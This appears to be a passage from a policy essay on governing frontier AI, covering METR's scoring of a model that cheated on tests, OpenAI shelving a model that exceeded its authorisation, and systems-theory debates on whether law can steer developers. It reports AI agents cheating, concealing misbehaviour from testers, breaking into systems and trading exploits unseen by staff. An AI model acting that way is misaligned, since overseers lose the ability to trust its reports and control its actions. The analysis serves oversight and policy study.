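| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
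| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unlawful |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Unlawful |

The same model, on the same tasks, is therefore either well within the limit or more than eleven times over it. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

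The legislature could specify METR's usual method, but it would then have to decide how to handle uncertainty. Both intervals in the table include 24 hours. If the developer had to show with 95 per cent confidence that its model was below the limit, Sol would fail even under the most favourable scoring. If the government had to show that the model was above the limit, Sol would pass on the first two calculations. Choosing who bears the burden of proof therefore means choosing how much risk to accept.

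The right way to count cheating also depends on the law's purpose. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the software task, so counting the theft as a success overstates its programming skill. But a regulator worried about loss of control might consider the ability to get around restrictions to be the dangerous skill. METR's usual method would even help a developer whose model cheats, because every detected attempt lowers the model's score. A better law would test for cheating separately instead of combining both dangers in one score.

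METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond existing models and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It also judged that Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement, a threshold OpenAI had set in its own safety framework.

METR's interpretation of Sol's misconduct would be even harder to turn into a rule. METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour so obviously, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A law that banned models caught deceiving their testers could therefore favour the ones that deceive successfully. METR says outsiders can't rule out hidden misbehaviour by testing a model shortly before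 release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No law specified how reliable the model had to be. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow a safety framework that the company writes itself.

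A regulator would have struggled to make this decision, partly because it might not have known about the tests. The AI Office's power over an unreleased model is disputed, and no American agency could have demanded the results or blocked the release.

It would also have needed a standard. Suppose an agent exceeds its instructions in one task out of 10,000, and customers give it ten million tasks a day, resulting in 1,000 daily incidents. In most of them the agent might only open a file it didn't need, but a few could resemble the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone would have to read the records to tell the difference. OpenAI's engineers could do that, and so could officials with the same access and training.

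OpenAI could stop the release on a suspicion, while an agency that refused a licence would have to give reasons that survived an appeal. A company can therefore sometimes act earlier than the state. But OpenAI can also release the model later without giving any reason. It decided to stop the release after a summer of embarrassing incidents, while the European Commission was asking questions, so its caution then is weak evidence of what it would do in a quieter year with a rival about to overtake it.

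### Checking without the power to stop

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it now belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. The table compares the bodies that check frontier models with the developers.

| Who checks | What it can see | Can it stop a release? |
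|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it records | Yes |
| METR and other private evaluators | What their agreements allow | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | What developers provide voluntarily | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST | What developers provide voluntarily | No |
| EU AI Office | Documents and models it has a legal right to demand | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

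The British and American institutes have shown that governments can do serious technical work. In 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, enough to design its own tests instead of only reading a company's results. But it depends on developers for early access, and a developer that disliked its findings could offer less time or a weaker version of the next model.

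Britain has not given its institute legal powers. Ritchie and colleagues report that the government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most powerful models but had not done so by mid-2025. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.

Private evaluators can face tighter constraints. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It says that the review of the Sol post did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed may see much more,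 but so far nobody has given them the power to stop a release.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission the power to have a model withdrawn from the EU market. It had not used that power by early December 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard the authority to stop a model as unproven until someone has used or tested it, and they suggest testing it under independent observation. The AI Office could do this by rehearsing a withdrawal with a developer.

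Many other governments have created institutions faster than they have built technical expertise. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in laws and organisations. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy risky models. The assessment used only public information, so it may have missed confidential work, and several Chinese AI companies contributed to the report. Its general finding is still plausible, because a government can set up an institute in months but needs years to train people who can spot flaws in a developer's tests.

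### Should the public or the developer decide?

The argument for leaving the decision to developers is mainly that they know the model better. Their engineers have used it for months, can repeat a doubtful test overnight and know which results surprised them. An official sees a selection of the records for a few weeks. An ill-informed regulator could block a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence in it.

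Developers' better knowledge gives them a good claim to estimate a model's risk, but it does not entitle them to decide how much risk everyone else should bear. A company earns the revenue from a release while other people may suffer much of the harm, so it has a reason to accept more risk than they would. Competition makes this worse because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them may go faster than any of them thinks wise.

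Developers also know less than this argument assumes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. Spread evenly, that is about one per cent a year, roughly 100 times the level that Britain's safety regulator treats as normally intolerable. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about AI in general, not a measurement of one model, and many experts would put it far lower. But when a senior safety researcher believes the risk is this large, it is hard to justify letting the companies creating it decide what is safe enough.

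Letting the government decide has its own dangers. A government that wants to stay ahead of China may accept more risk than a cautious developer would, and a president could use a licensing power to punish a company whose chatbot he disliked. Clear criteria and access to the courts protect against this kind of abuse better than they protect against excessive risk-taking. Voters can at least remove a government that takes too many risks with their safety, which they can't do to a company's board.

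A sensible division of responsibility would have the legislature decide which harms matter most, how unlikely they must be and who bears the burden of proof. The developer would estimate the risk in a safety case. Independent evaluators with a legal right of access would check the safety case and report choices such as how to score tests on which the model cheated. An agency would then decide whether the developer had met the burden of proof. The agency would need enough experts to notice when a technical assumption amounts to a political choice, but it would not need to know the model as well as the developer does.

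The arrangement would work only if checking kept up with development. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If checking took six months and developers produced a substantially new model every three, the agency would have to delay releases or approve models that nobody had properly examined. The legislature should decide in advance which the agency should do, because an agency under commercial pressure would find it easier to approve the models.

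## Why do systems theorists doubt that law can steer science and industry?

A legislature that tells an agency to refuse to approve unsafe models assumes that developers will respond roughly as it intended. Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998), a German sociologist with a law degree, thought this assumption was wrong about how modern society is structured. His objection would apply even to a government with clear authority, plenty of experts and full access to the laboratories.

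### Function systems and their codes

In *Globalization or World Society?* (1997), Luhmann defines society as a network of communications and places human minds and bodies outside it, in its environment. Each communication refers to earlier ones and limits what can sensibly follow. A payment, for example, depends on earlier payments that gave the payer the money, and it lets the recipient pay someone else.

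Luhmann argues that since the late Middle Ages, society has gradually gone from being divided mainly by rank to being divided mainly by function. He calls law, science, the economy and politics function systems because each handles one kind of task for the whole of society. Each also works by its own two-sided distinction, or code. The table gives four codes and, for each, the corresponding question about a statute requiring developers to release only safe models.

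| Function system | Code | Question about the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal / illegal | Does this release breach it? |
| Economy | Paying / not paying | Does compliance cost less than fines and lost sales? |
| Science | True / false | Can any test establish that a model is safe? |
| Politics | Government / opposition | Will passing it help us win or keep office? |

Suppose a statute requires only that models be safe. A developer's finance director will treat this as a cost, set aside money for lawyers and testers, and compare that sum with the likely fines. A researcher at the same company will treat "safe" as an open question and design an experiment. Neither has misunderstood the statute, but the result is a budget line and a research project, which may or may not produce the safe models legislators wanted.

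Luhmann also distinguished a system's code from its programmes, the changeable criteria for applying the code. In science these are theories and methods, and in the economy they include budgets and investment plans. The true/false code of science stays the same for centuries, while programmes change constantly and can do so in response to outside events, including new laws. This makes his theory less extreme than its reputation, since a grant can move 50 researchers from one question to another without changing the code of science.

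### Closed but not isolated

Luhmann's thesis of operational closure is that a function system, such as science, produces all its own operations, and that outsiders can disturb it but not direct it. He writes that "no system can operate outside of its own boundaries". For example, a parliament could vote that a theorem is true, but no mathematician could use the vote as a step in a proof.

A closed system can still react to its environment. Luhmann calls an outside disturbance an "irritation" and a lasting link through which systems disturb each other a "structural coupling". Taxes couple politics to the economy, and a constitution couples politics to law. A coupling guarantees that a disturbance will reach the other system, but it does not determine how that system responds. If a government taxed advanced chips, every developer would have to revise its budget, but whether it trained smaller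 models, raised its prices or rented chips abroad would depend on the rest of that budget.

Law works in the same way, as Ubilla explains in *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms* (2024). It is normatively closed, because only law can decide what counts as law, and cognitively open, because judges have to learn facts from elsewhere. If half of all developers ignored a duty to report incidents, a judge would not conclude that the duty had lapsed. But the judge would have to ask engineers whether a particular event had happened. Luhmann feared that politicians would overstrain law if they used it mainly to produce results, because judges would have to keep adjusting the rules to the latest facts and people could no longer rely on them.

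### Why politics can steer only itself

Luhmann applied these ideas to government in "Limits of Steering", a chapter of his 1988 book on the economy that appeared in English in 1997. Following cybernetics, the study of control, he defined steering as reducing a difference. For example, if a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it turns on the heating until the difference disappears. *魯曼對於政治調控的看法* (2019), a Taiwanese article on Luhmann's view of political steering, stresses his further condition that a system can steer only by a difference it has set for itself.

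Suppose a government counts 40 serious AI incidents in a year and wants no more than ten. It introduces heavy fines, the next year's count is nine, and the minister announces a success. The target, the count and the announcement all belong to politics. Developers, meanwhile, were reducing their own gap between expected legal costs and what they had budgeted. Some may have made their models safer, while others may have told their lawyers to read "serious" more narrowly. The government has certainly changed its own statistics and its standing with voters, but it cannot tell from the count what it has changed in the laboratories.

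Timing adds to the problem. Everything in society happens at once, so officials can affect only what developers do later, and by then the developers will have changed for reasons of their own. Luhmann concluded that politics can steer only itself. He granted that its decisions have enormous effects on everyone else, but he didn't count these effects as steering because other systems' programmes determine them.

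In *Politische Steuerung* (2020), a debate paper reprinted after his death, Luhmann calls it pointless to ask whether a society or an economy can be steered. The answer would certainly be no, he writes, but only because the question is badly put. He thinks it makes more sense to ask how each system steers itself while the others do the same.

National borders make the mismatch worse. Luhmann treats science and the economy as parts of one world society, where science is divided by discipline and research field rather than by nation. In his account, only politics is divided into territories, and their borders are mere political conventions. Claims about a training method published in Hangzhou are equally true or false in Houston, but a ban on the method applies only within the country that imposes it.

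In *Die Politik der Gesellschaft* (2000), Luhmann warns against trying to solve these problems by putting politics back in charge of the other systems. He argues that modern society has come to depend on what its specialised systems produce, so changing the basic form of specialisation would have catastrophic consequences. His follower Helmut Willke agrees that hierarchy is no longer an option as the overall principle. But in *Forms of Societal Self-Steering*, he still allows for "contextual intervention", in which a government changes the conditions around a system and leaves the system to respond.

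Luhmann's premise that nobody outside science can perform a scientific operation is true almost by definition, but it doesn't support his conclusion that nobody outside can bring about an intended result. He once compared the welfare state to inflating cows to get more milk. A farmer can't make milk herself, but she still knows fairly well how better feed will affect a cow's yield.

Luhmann can close the gap only by also claiming that outsiders cannot predict how a system will respond. His reason is that a function system's response depends on its own past as well as on the latest input, so the same fine may alarm a company one year and be a routine expense the next. How unpredictable this makes companies and laboratories is a question of fact that no definition of a system can settle.

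### The regulatory trilemma

The legal theorist Gunther Teubner accepted most of Luhmann's theory but thought law could still achieve something. According to Ubilla, Teubner held that regulation succeeds when both the law and the regulated field can keep working in their own ways. A rule that does not meet this condition fails in one of three ways, which Teubner called the regulatory trilemma. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

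- **The field ignores the rule.** A statute requires the board of each developer to certify every quarter that its models are "aligned with human values". Lawyers draft a standard paragraph, the directors sign it, and no engineer ever reads it. Everyone complies and nothing changes in the laboratory.
- **The rule damages the field.** A statute requires official approval, which takes ten days, for every change to a training procedure. A safety team that used to run 30 small experiments a week, each suggested by the last, can now complete about three such steps a month. It gives up the most exploratory work, including the work most likely to reveal a hidden fault.
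- **The rule damages the law.** A statute tells judges to ban any model that is "insufficiently aligned". No legal method can answer that question, so each judge adopts the view of whichever expert sounds more convincing. Two courts reach opposite results about the same model, and developers can no longer tell from the statute what is lawful.

These dangers are recognisable, and a legislative drafter could usefully check a bill against each of them. The trilemma is weaker as a theory of why laws fail, because it is too easy to apply afterwards. Teubner can say that a rule worked because it respected how the field operates, or failed because it did not. To test the claim, someone would have to judge whether a law suited the field before it took effect, and then see whether it worked.

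Teubner's remedy was reflexive law, which prescribes the organisation and procedure for self-regulation but not the outcome. In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, a reply to one of his critics, he argues that strict legal formalism adequately expresses law's autonomy but can't deal satisfactorily with the autonomy of other parts of society.

### What law can't do to science

Science offers the clearest case for closure. A law can fund an inquiry or forbid it, but it can't make a result true. The Soviet Union tried harder than most states to dictate scientific results. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that he could turn winter wheat into spring wheat by exposing it to cold, and that its offspring would inherit the change. In 1948, with Stalin's support, his doctrine became official, and geneticists lost their posts. Nikolai Vavilov, the most eminent Soviet geneticist,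 had already died in prison.

The Soviet government thus had almost complete control over the direction of research for more than a decade, but this did not change the heredity of wheat. Biologists elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, and Lysenko lost his institute in 1965. The case supports Luhmann on truth, because the state could not determine what Soviet biologists found. But it counts against him on direction, because the state did control what they were allowed to look for, and did enormous harm by doing so.

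The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, alarmed by Soviet planning, argued that governments should also leave the direction of research alone. He wrote of them, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." His essay "The Republic of Science" (1962) imagines a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They work best in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever someone else fits a piece. If they all had to wait for orders from a central office, they could hardly work faster than the office could decide what to do. Scientists coordinate in the same way as the puzzle solvers when they read one another's papers and choose the next promising problem.

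He also argued that nobody can foresee which research will be useful. He recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were on a BBC programme when someone asked about practical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded six months later.

The same story can support the opposite conclusion. While Polanyi was on the radio, the American government was directing tens of thousands of people towards this application, and it succeeded. It could do so because physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and understood it well enough to divide up the remaining work.

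In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, working at a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg, turned this kind of observation into a theory called the finalization thesis. They argued that a young science has to follow its own problems, because researchers don't yet know the right questions. Once it has a mature basic theory, society can set the goals for developing it further. For instance, the basic equations of fluid flow date from the nineteenth century, and later researchers built special theories on them for aircraft wings. Critics accused the group of inviting the state to take over science. They also objected that nobody can be sure a theory is mature, and that physicists around 1890 would have been wrong to think theirs was.

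The finalization thesis supports steering some parts of AI more than others. Developers can predict fairly well how much a model's general error will fall if they use more data and computation, so a government could probably push them towards cheaper or smaller models. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a network acquires a particular aim. By the Starnberg group's criteria, alignment seems too immature a field for governments to direct, though money can attract more people to it.

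Polanyi's republic of science is also a poor description of a frontier laboratory. Its researchers often cannot publish, so outsiders can't see their results, and executives choose projects partly for revenue. Government direction would therefore often replace a company's direction rather than the free choice of scientists. Luhmann's theory allows for this because it lets the same project be both an investment and an experiment. But this also means that the closure of science gives a commercial research programme little protection from a regulator who changes which projects are profitable.

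Politics also helps to keep science independent. Wansleben (2016) points out in *Ghost in the Machine* that Luhmann regarded the rule of law and fundamental rights as safeguards, built into politics itself, that keep the function systems separate. Germany's constitutional guarantee of free research is an example. A parliament or court that maintains such a guarantee limits its own power over science, and there would be little need for that limit if science were already beyond its reach.

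### Organisations act, systems don't

Luhmann debated steering with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf at a congress of German political scientists in 1988. Scharpf objected that only organisations and people act, and that governments deal with them rather than with function systems such as the economy. The AI Office, for example, asked about ten developers for documents. Each of those companies employs lawyers, accountants and scientists who have to agree on one answer, so managers translate between the codes every day.

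Luhmann's theory is compatible with part of Scharpf's point, since he accepted that organisations, unlike function systems, can communicate with the outside world. He could still reply that a company answers according to its own decisions, and that it can send the AI Office a prompt, complete letter without changing anything in the laboratory. Scharpf's point establishes that law can get a response from a developer. Scharpf thinks that getting the intended response depends on political institutions, which vary and which governments can reform.

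Mayntz and Scharpf returned to the dispute with Luhmann in *Politische Steuerung*, a lecture they gave in 2004 when they received a prize in his memory. Their research had found that some government programmes achieved their aims while others collapsed. During the economic crisis of the 1970s, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices, while others suffered mass unemployment and rising inflation. All of them had a market economy with the same code, so the code can't explain the difference.

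Mayntz and Scharpf looked for the conditions behind these successes, which a systems theorist could treat as luck, and found that resistance usually came from identifiable actors. Mayntz's work on German health care, for example, traced failed reforms to organised groups that could act together against the government, not to medicine being closed to outside influence. Mayntz and Scharpf also cite research showing that financial incentives change companies' decisions much more when a government accompanies them with persuasion. This is hard to reconcile with Luhmann's view that a system experiences messages from outside only as irritation.

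The main argument against this view is that states once reversed the economy's growing autonomy. International trade and investment peaked before the First World War, collapsed between the wars when states imposed tariffs and currency controls, and did not pass the old peak until the late 1980s. Governments had clearly lost much of their control over national economies since the 1960s, which seemed to support the view. But if the economy had simply been growing more autonomous by its own logic, states could hardly have reversed the trend for half a century.

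Governments had also designed the post-war recovery. They fixed exchange rates by treaty, lowered tariffs in stages and kept the right to control capital. Then, from the late 1970s, they abolished capital controls, which Mayntz and Scharpf consider the most important step. Owners of capital could then invest wherever the after-tax return was highest, and states had to attract them. Economists had persuaded politicians to abolish the controls through seminars, the business press and exchanges of staff with finance ministries, so even the loss of control began with one system communicating quite successfully with another.

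Mayntz and Scharpf concede that governments now steer the economy less precisely than they did 30 years earlier, and that international bodies have not made up for the loss. They compare economic policy to a regatta in changing weather, with different boats and unreliable compasses, where a crew can't guarantee when it will arrive but can still steer. They also admit that an approach centred on actors can underestimate how strongly a field's own way of thinking influences the people in it. For example, a developer's finance director and its researcher would still read the statute differently, whatever their company decided.

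Erhard Blankenburg, a sociologist of law, criticized the theory on different grounds. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism* (1984), he warned against applying a theory about one level of society to another. For instance, a theory of how lawyers justify their rules doesn't explain how people use those rules. The same warning applies to Luhmann's codes. Scientific arguments are judged by whether they are true, but that doesn't show how a scientist will respond to an inspector.

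Blankenburg disputed Teubner's claim that law was evolving from detailed commands towards procedures. He found that procedures usually added to the commands instead of replacing them. German reformers created labour courts in the 1920s as part of a new economic constitution. When Blankenburg wrote, the courts mostly heard cases from people who had already lost their jobs, and usually dealt with the money, so they did not directly achieve the law's aim of preventing unfair dismissals. But the threat of a lawsuit made large companies write detailed internal rules, so the law still changed how employers behaved. This suggests that the greater practical danger may be that law enters a field and keeps growing until people avoid it, rather than that it cannot enter at all.

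### Reach that states build

The British sociologist Michael Mann's theory of state power offers another explanation for weak steering. "The Autonomous Power of the State" (1984) distinguishes despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone, from infrastructural power, which is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor had the despotic power to have almost any subject executed, but he lacked the infrastructural power to find out what most of them earned, let alone tax it at source, as modern democracies do.

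States acquired that ability slowly, with the help of literacy, standard weights and measures, coinage and faster transport. Employers were deducting tax from wages a century or two after 1750, though someone writing in that year could easily have concluded that private incomes were inherently beyond the reach of government. Mann adds that states took over most of these techniques from the rest of society rather than inventing them.

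Frontier AI may be at a similar stage. An agency that wants to know what a developer's AI agents are doing needs searchable logs, a register of large computing clusters and staff who can interpret this information. Developers and private evaluators already have many of the necessary methods, so officials could adopt them as earlier officials adopted bookkeeping. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build such capacity within a few years.

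Mann's explanation also has a limit. Administrative capacity lets a tax office find out what someone earns because the employer knows it, but it can't help an official predict how a model will behave in a situation that neither its developer nor anyone else understands.

### Newer systems theory and AI

Later systems theorists have mostly moved away from Luhmann's flat denial. In *Irritation Design*, Mölders (2021) argues that steering is still a viable concept under certain conditions. He accepts that those whom a government wants to influence have their own ways of working, but argues that theorists need to revise their picture of who steers, whom they steer and how. In AI, for example, outside researchers rather than officials exposed what OpenAI's agents had done on a German wiki and at RubyGems, and publicising such a finding can disturb a company and a regulator at the same time.

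Ubilla looks for common ground between Luhmann and Teubner in legal forms that can adapt to new information. He argues that some legal devices can increase both the stability of norms and the law's openness to facts. His test case is a conservation property right that Chile recently enacted, but the idea also fits the EU's compute threshold. The duty to notify stays the same, while the Commission can change the threshold as it learns more. This helps a rule keep up with a field, but it does not show that the field will move in the desired direction.

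AI raises a problem that Luhmann did not expect, because he held that only human consciousness is directly coupled to society and can disturb communication in a way that society can use. The sociologist Elena Esposito, in *Artificial Communication* (2022), argues that algorithms can take part in communication without thinking. If she is right, part of what happens inside an AI company no longer passes through anyone's mind. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged working exploits on a message board that no employee was reading. A new statute disturbs the people who hear about it, but it will affect such exchanges only if someone writes it into the agents' instructions or permissions.

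In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Teubner ask what social situation an AI system is part of before they ask what the law should do. They distinguish three situations that pose different problems: a program acts for someone, a person and a program act together and nobody can separate their contributions, or many programs interact. In the third, there may be no single actor to command. Scharpf's reply to Luhmann assumed that governments can find an organisation behind every action. That assumption usually holds for a developer's own agents, but it is less secure when agents from many companies interact.

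### Closure or lack of capacity?

Both theories predict that governments will often fail, so a list of failures does not show which is right. They differ over what should happen when a government gains capacity. If lack of capacity is the problem, more staff, better access and clearer rules should bring results closer to the stated aim, and countries with stronger agencies should do better. If closure is the problem, extra capacity should produce more activity without bringing results closer to that aim.

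Suppose an agency doubles the number of inspectors enforcing two duties on developers, to log access to model weights and to pursue original safety research. The share of developers with complete logs rises from 60 to 95 per cent. The number of safety research reports doubles, but independent reviewers find no more new results in them than before. This would suggest that enforcement capacity limits compliance with the first duty and something closer to closure limits the second. To make the test fair, the agency would have to publish its aims and measures beforehand, because a systems theorist can redescribe any success as self-steering. For example, a theorist could say that carmakers steered themselves under the Clean Air Act, even though the air became cleaner as Congress had intended.

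The record of AI regulation is too short for such a test, though parts of it already support one side or the other. American chip controls are the best example for Luhmann, because officials wanted neither Nvidia's redesigned chip nor DeepSeek's more efficient training methods. But any economist would have predicted Nvidia's redesign, and officials closed that gap a year later. Regulators can plan for a predictable response, so the redesign is evidence of poor drafting more than of closure.

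Political choices explain much of the rest, as Mayntz and Scharpf would expect. President Trump revoked the federal duty to report large training runs, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft. Governments withdrew or delayed these rules themselves, so the failures don't show that developers are impossible to steer. Other problems come from a lack of capacity. For example, the European Commission had to learn of some incidents from the press.

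Governments have mostly got the documents they demanded. OpenAI and Anthropic published the training-data summaries that California required, and both sent incident reports to Brussels. This is evidence against the strongest version of closure, but documents are the easiest thing to demand. Nobody has yet shown that a binding rule made a frontier model safer or changed which safety questions a laboratory chose to investigate. The Commission could produce better evidence if it ordered a developer to change how it isolates dangerous tests, and evaluators measured how often agents escaped before and after the order.

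## Can law make developers govern themselves?

If the European Commission told a developer how to isolate its dangerous tests, officials would have to know which methods work. Most frontier AI laws avoid this problem by requiring developers to decide for themselves how to control their risks, write down their decision and follow it. Teubner supplied a theory for this kind of law, and regulators of food, chemicals and oil drilling have decades of experience with it.

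### What reflexive law changes

Teubner's *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983) separates reflexive law from two older kinds and uses contracts to show the difference. Under formal law, a contract is valid if the parties really agreed to it, whatever its terms. Substantive law changes the terms, for example by capping rent. Reflexive law leaves the terms to the parties but changes how they bargain. It is meant to give them roughly equal power and to make them consider outsiders the deal may harm.

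A substantive law might set a maximum risk for a dangerous model. A reflexive law might instead give the head of safety testing a vote on every release and require the board to hear from outside scientists beforehand. The state would then accept whatever the company decided. Teubner expected this to work better than direct commands, which he thought would run into the regulatory trilemma. He still wanted the state to be involved, and described arrangements in which a private body takes over a public task while the state monitors it, ready to reorganise it if it proves unaccountable.

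Equal bargaining power inside a company is hard to achieve, and American states have taken only small steps towards it. Connecticut has a narrow law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for safety staff. The company must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on its response, and must share reports with its directors every quarter. These requirements make worried engineers more likely to be heard but don't give them a vote in the company's decisions.

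### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a more practical version, enforced self-regulation, in 1982, and developed it with the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes safety rules to suit its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back if they are too lax. The company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and if managers overrule them, the head of compliance must tell the agency. The agency also checks that the compliance staff are doing their job. Courts can punish a breach of the company's rules as they would a breach of public ones.

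One drawback is that officials must read and judge a separate set of rules for every company. That would be a heavy burden with 10,000 food factories, but only about ten companies develop the most advanced AI models.

In 2003 the American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave the name "management-based regulation" to a broader group of rules that require companies to plan how they will control a risk. They argued that these rules make most sense when companies differ and officials can't easily measure the result. If companies are much alike and officials know which equipment works, the government can require that equipment instead. If officials can measure the result, as with car exhaust, the government can set a limit and let companies choose the method.

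Frontier AI fits that description well, since developers' methods differ and safety has no agreed measure. But the lack of a measure makes it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one. US meat plants have had to write their own plans against contamination since the late 1990s, but there a laboratory can test the meat for salmonella to see whether a plan works. Hadfield accepts leaving such decisions to companies in food safety, where people understand the risks, but not in AI.

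### From framework to audit

California, New York and Illinois have written nearly the same duties into law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must describe, including how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats the list but requires the developer to describe each topic "in detail".

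Suppose in January 2028 a developer covered by the Illinois act publishes a framework with one clear threshold. If a model can break into a realistic test network without human help, the company will let no more than 50 named employees handle the model's weights. In April a new model crosses that threshold. The company must apply the restriction, because the act requires it to comply with its own framework. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

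In June, 80 people have access to the weights. The company has broken its framework, but it probably doesn't have to report this, because unauthorised access to weights is a reportable incident under the act only if someone is killed or injured. The company would have 72 hours to report an incident that did qualify, or 24 if people were in imminent danger. An independent auditor should discover the 30 extra people during the annual audit by comparing the access list with the framework. The state attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million if this was not the company's first violation. The larger sum is only 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large. New York has set the same maximum penalties, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

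The company chose the number 50 itself and could lawfully have chosen 500. If it had promised only "appropriate restrictions", a prosecutor would have struggled to prove a breach. These laws therefore expose developers to more legal risk when they make precise promises. New York's requirement for detail should reduce this problem if officials enforce it.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more than the American laws, according to a comparison in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Besides setting risk tiers, a developer that signs the Code must estimate when it might build a model that exceeds the highest tier, and name the points in development that will trigger extra tests. It must also report any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure within two days. The Code's first commitment is to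 adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks acceptable (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *AI Act Documents*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable a year later |
| Required content | Ten topics | The same ten, in detail | The same ten | Risk tiers, forecasts and points for extra tests |
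| Who chooses the danger thresholds | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the AI Office can challenge them |
| Standard the framework must meet | None | None | None | State of the art, with acceptable risks |
| Duty when the framework changes | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Notify the AI Office |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | None required | Annual audit | AI Office |

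Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory too. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025.

### Who may lower the standard?

Under Braithwaite's proposal, an agency approves the company's rules. The three American laws omit this step, so the developer writes its framework and can change it on its own. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes do not require advance notice or specify what counts as a good reason, and they apply the same requirements whether the change weakens or strengthens the framework.

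Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a developer can weaken its own commitments. The policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and on risk reports like the one METR criticised in May.

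California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its pledge. If the pledge was part of the framework the law requires, the company had to publish and explain the change, which it did anyway. After that, it had to comply only with the new version. The attorney general could not have rejected the explanation as inadequate.

SB 53 may not have applied even to that extent. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California could argue that the statute defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the policy counts as one whatever Anthropic calls it. If a court disagreed, developers could limit their legal frameworks to the promises that are safest to make and put their most ambitious ones in voluntary documents.

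New York's RAISE Act in its present form would have added nothing, even if it had been in force, but the version the legislature first passed might have. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could still have rewritten its policy, but the same legal minimum would have applied to every version of the policy.

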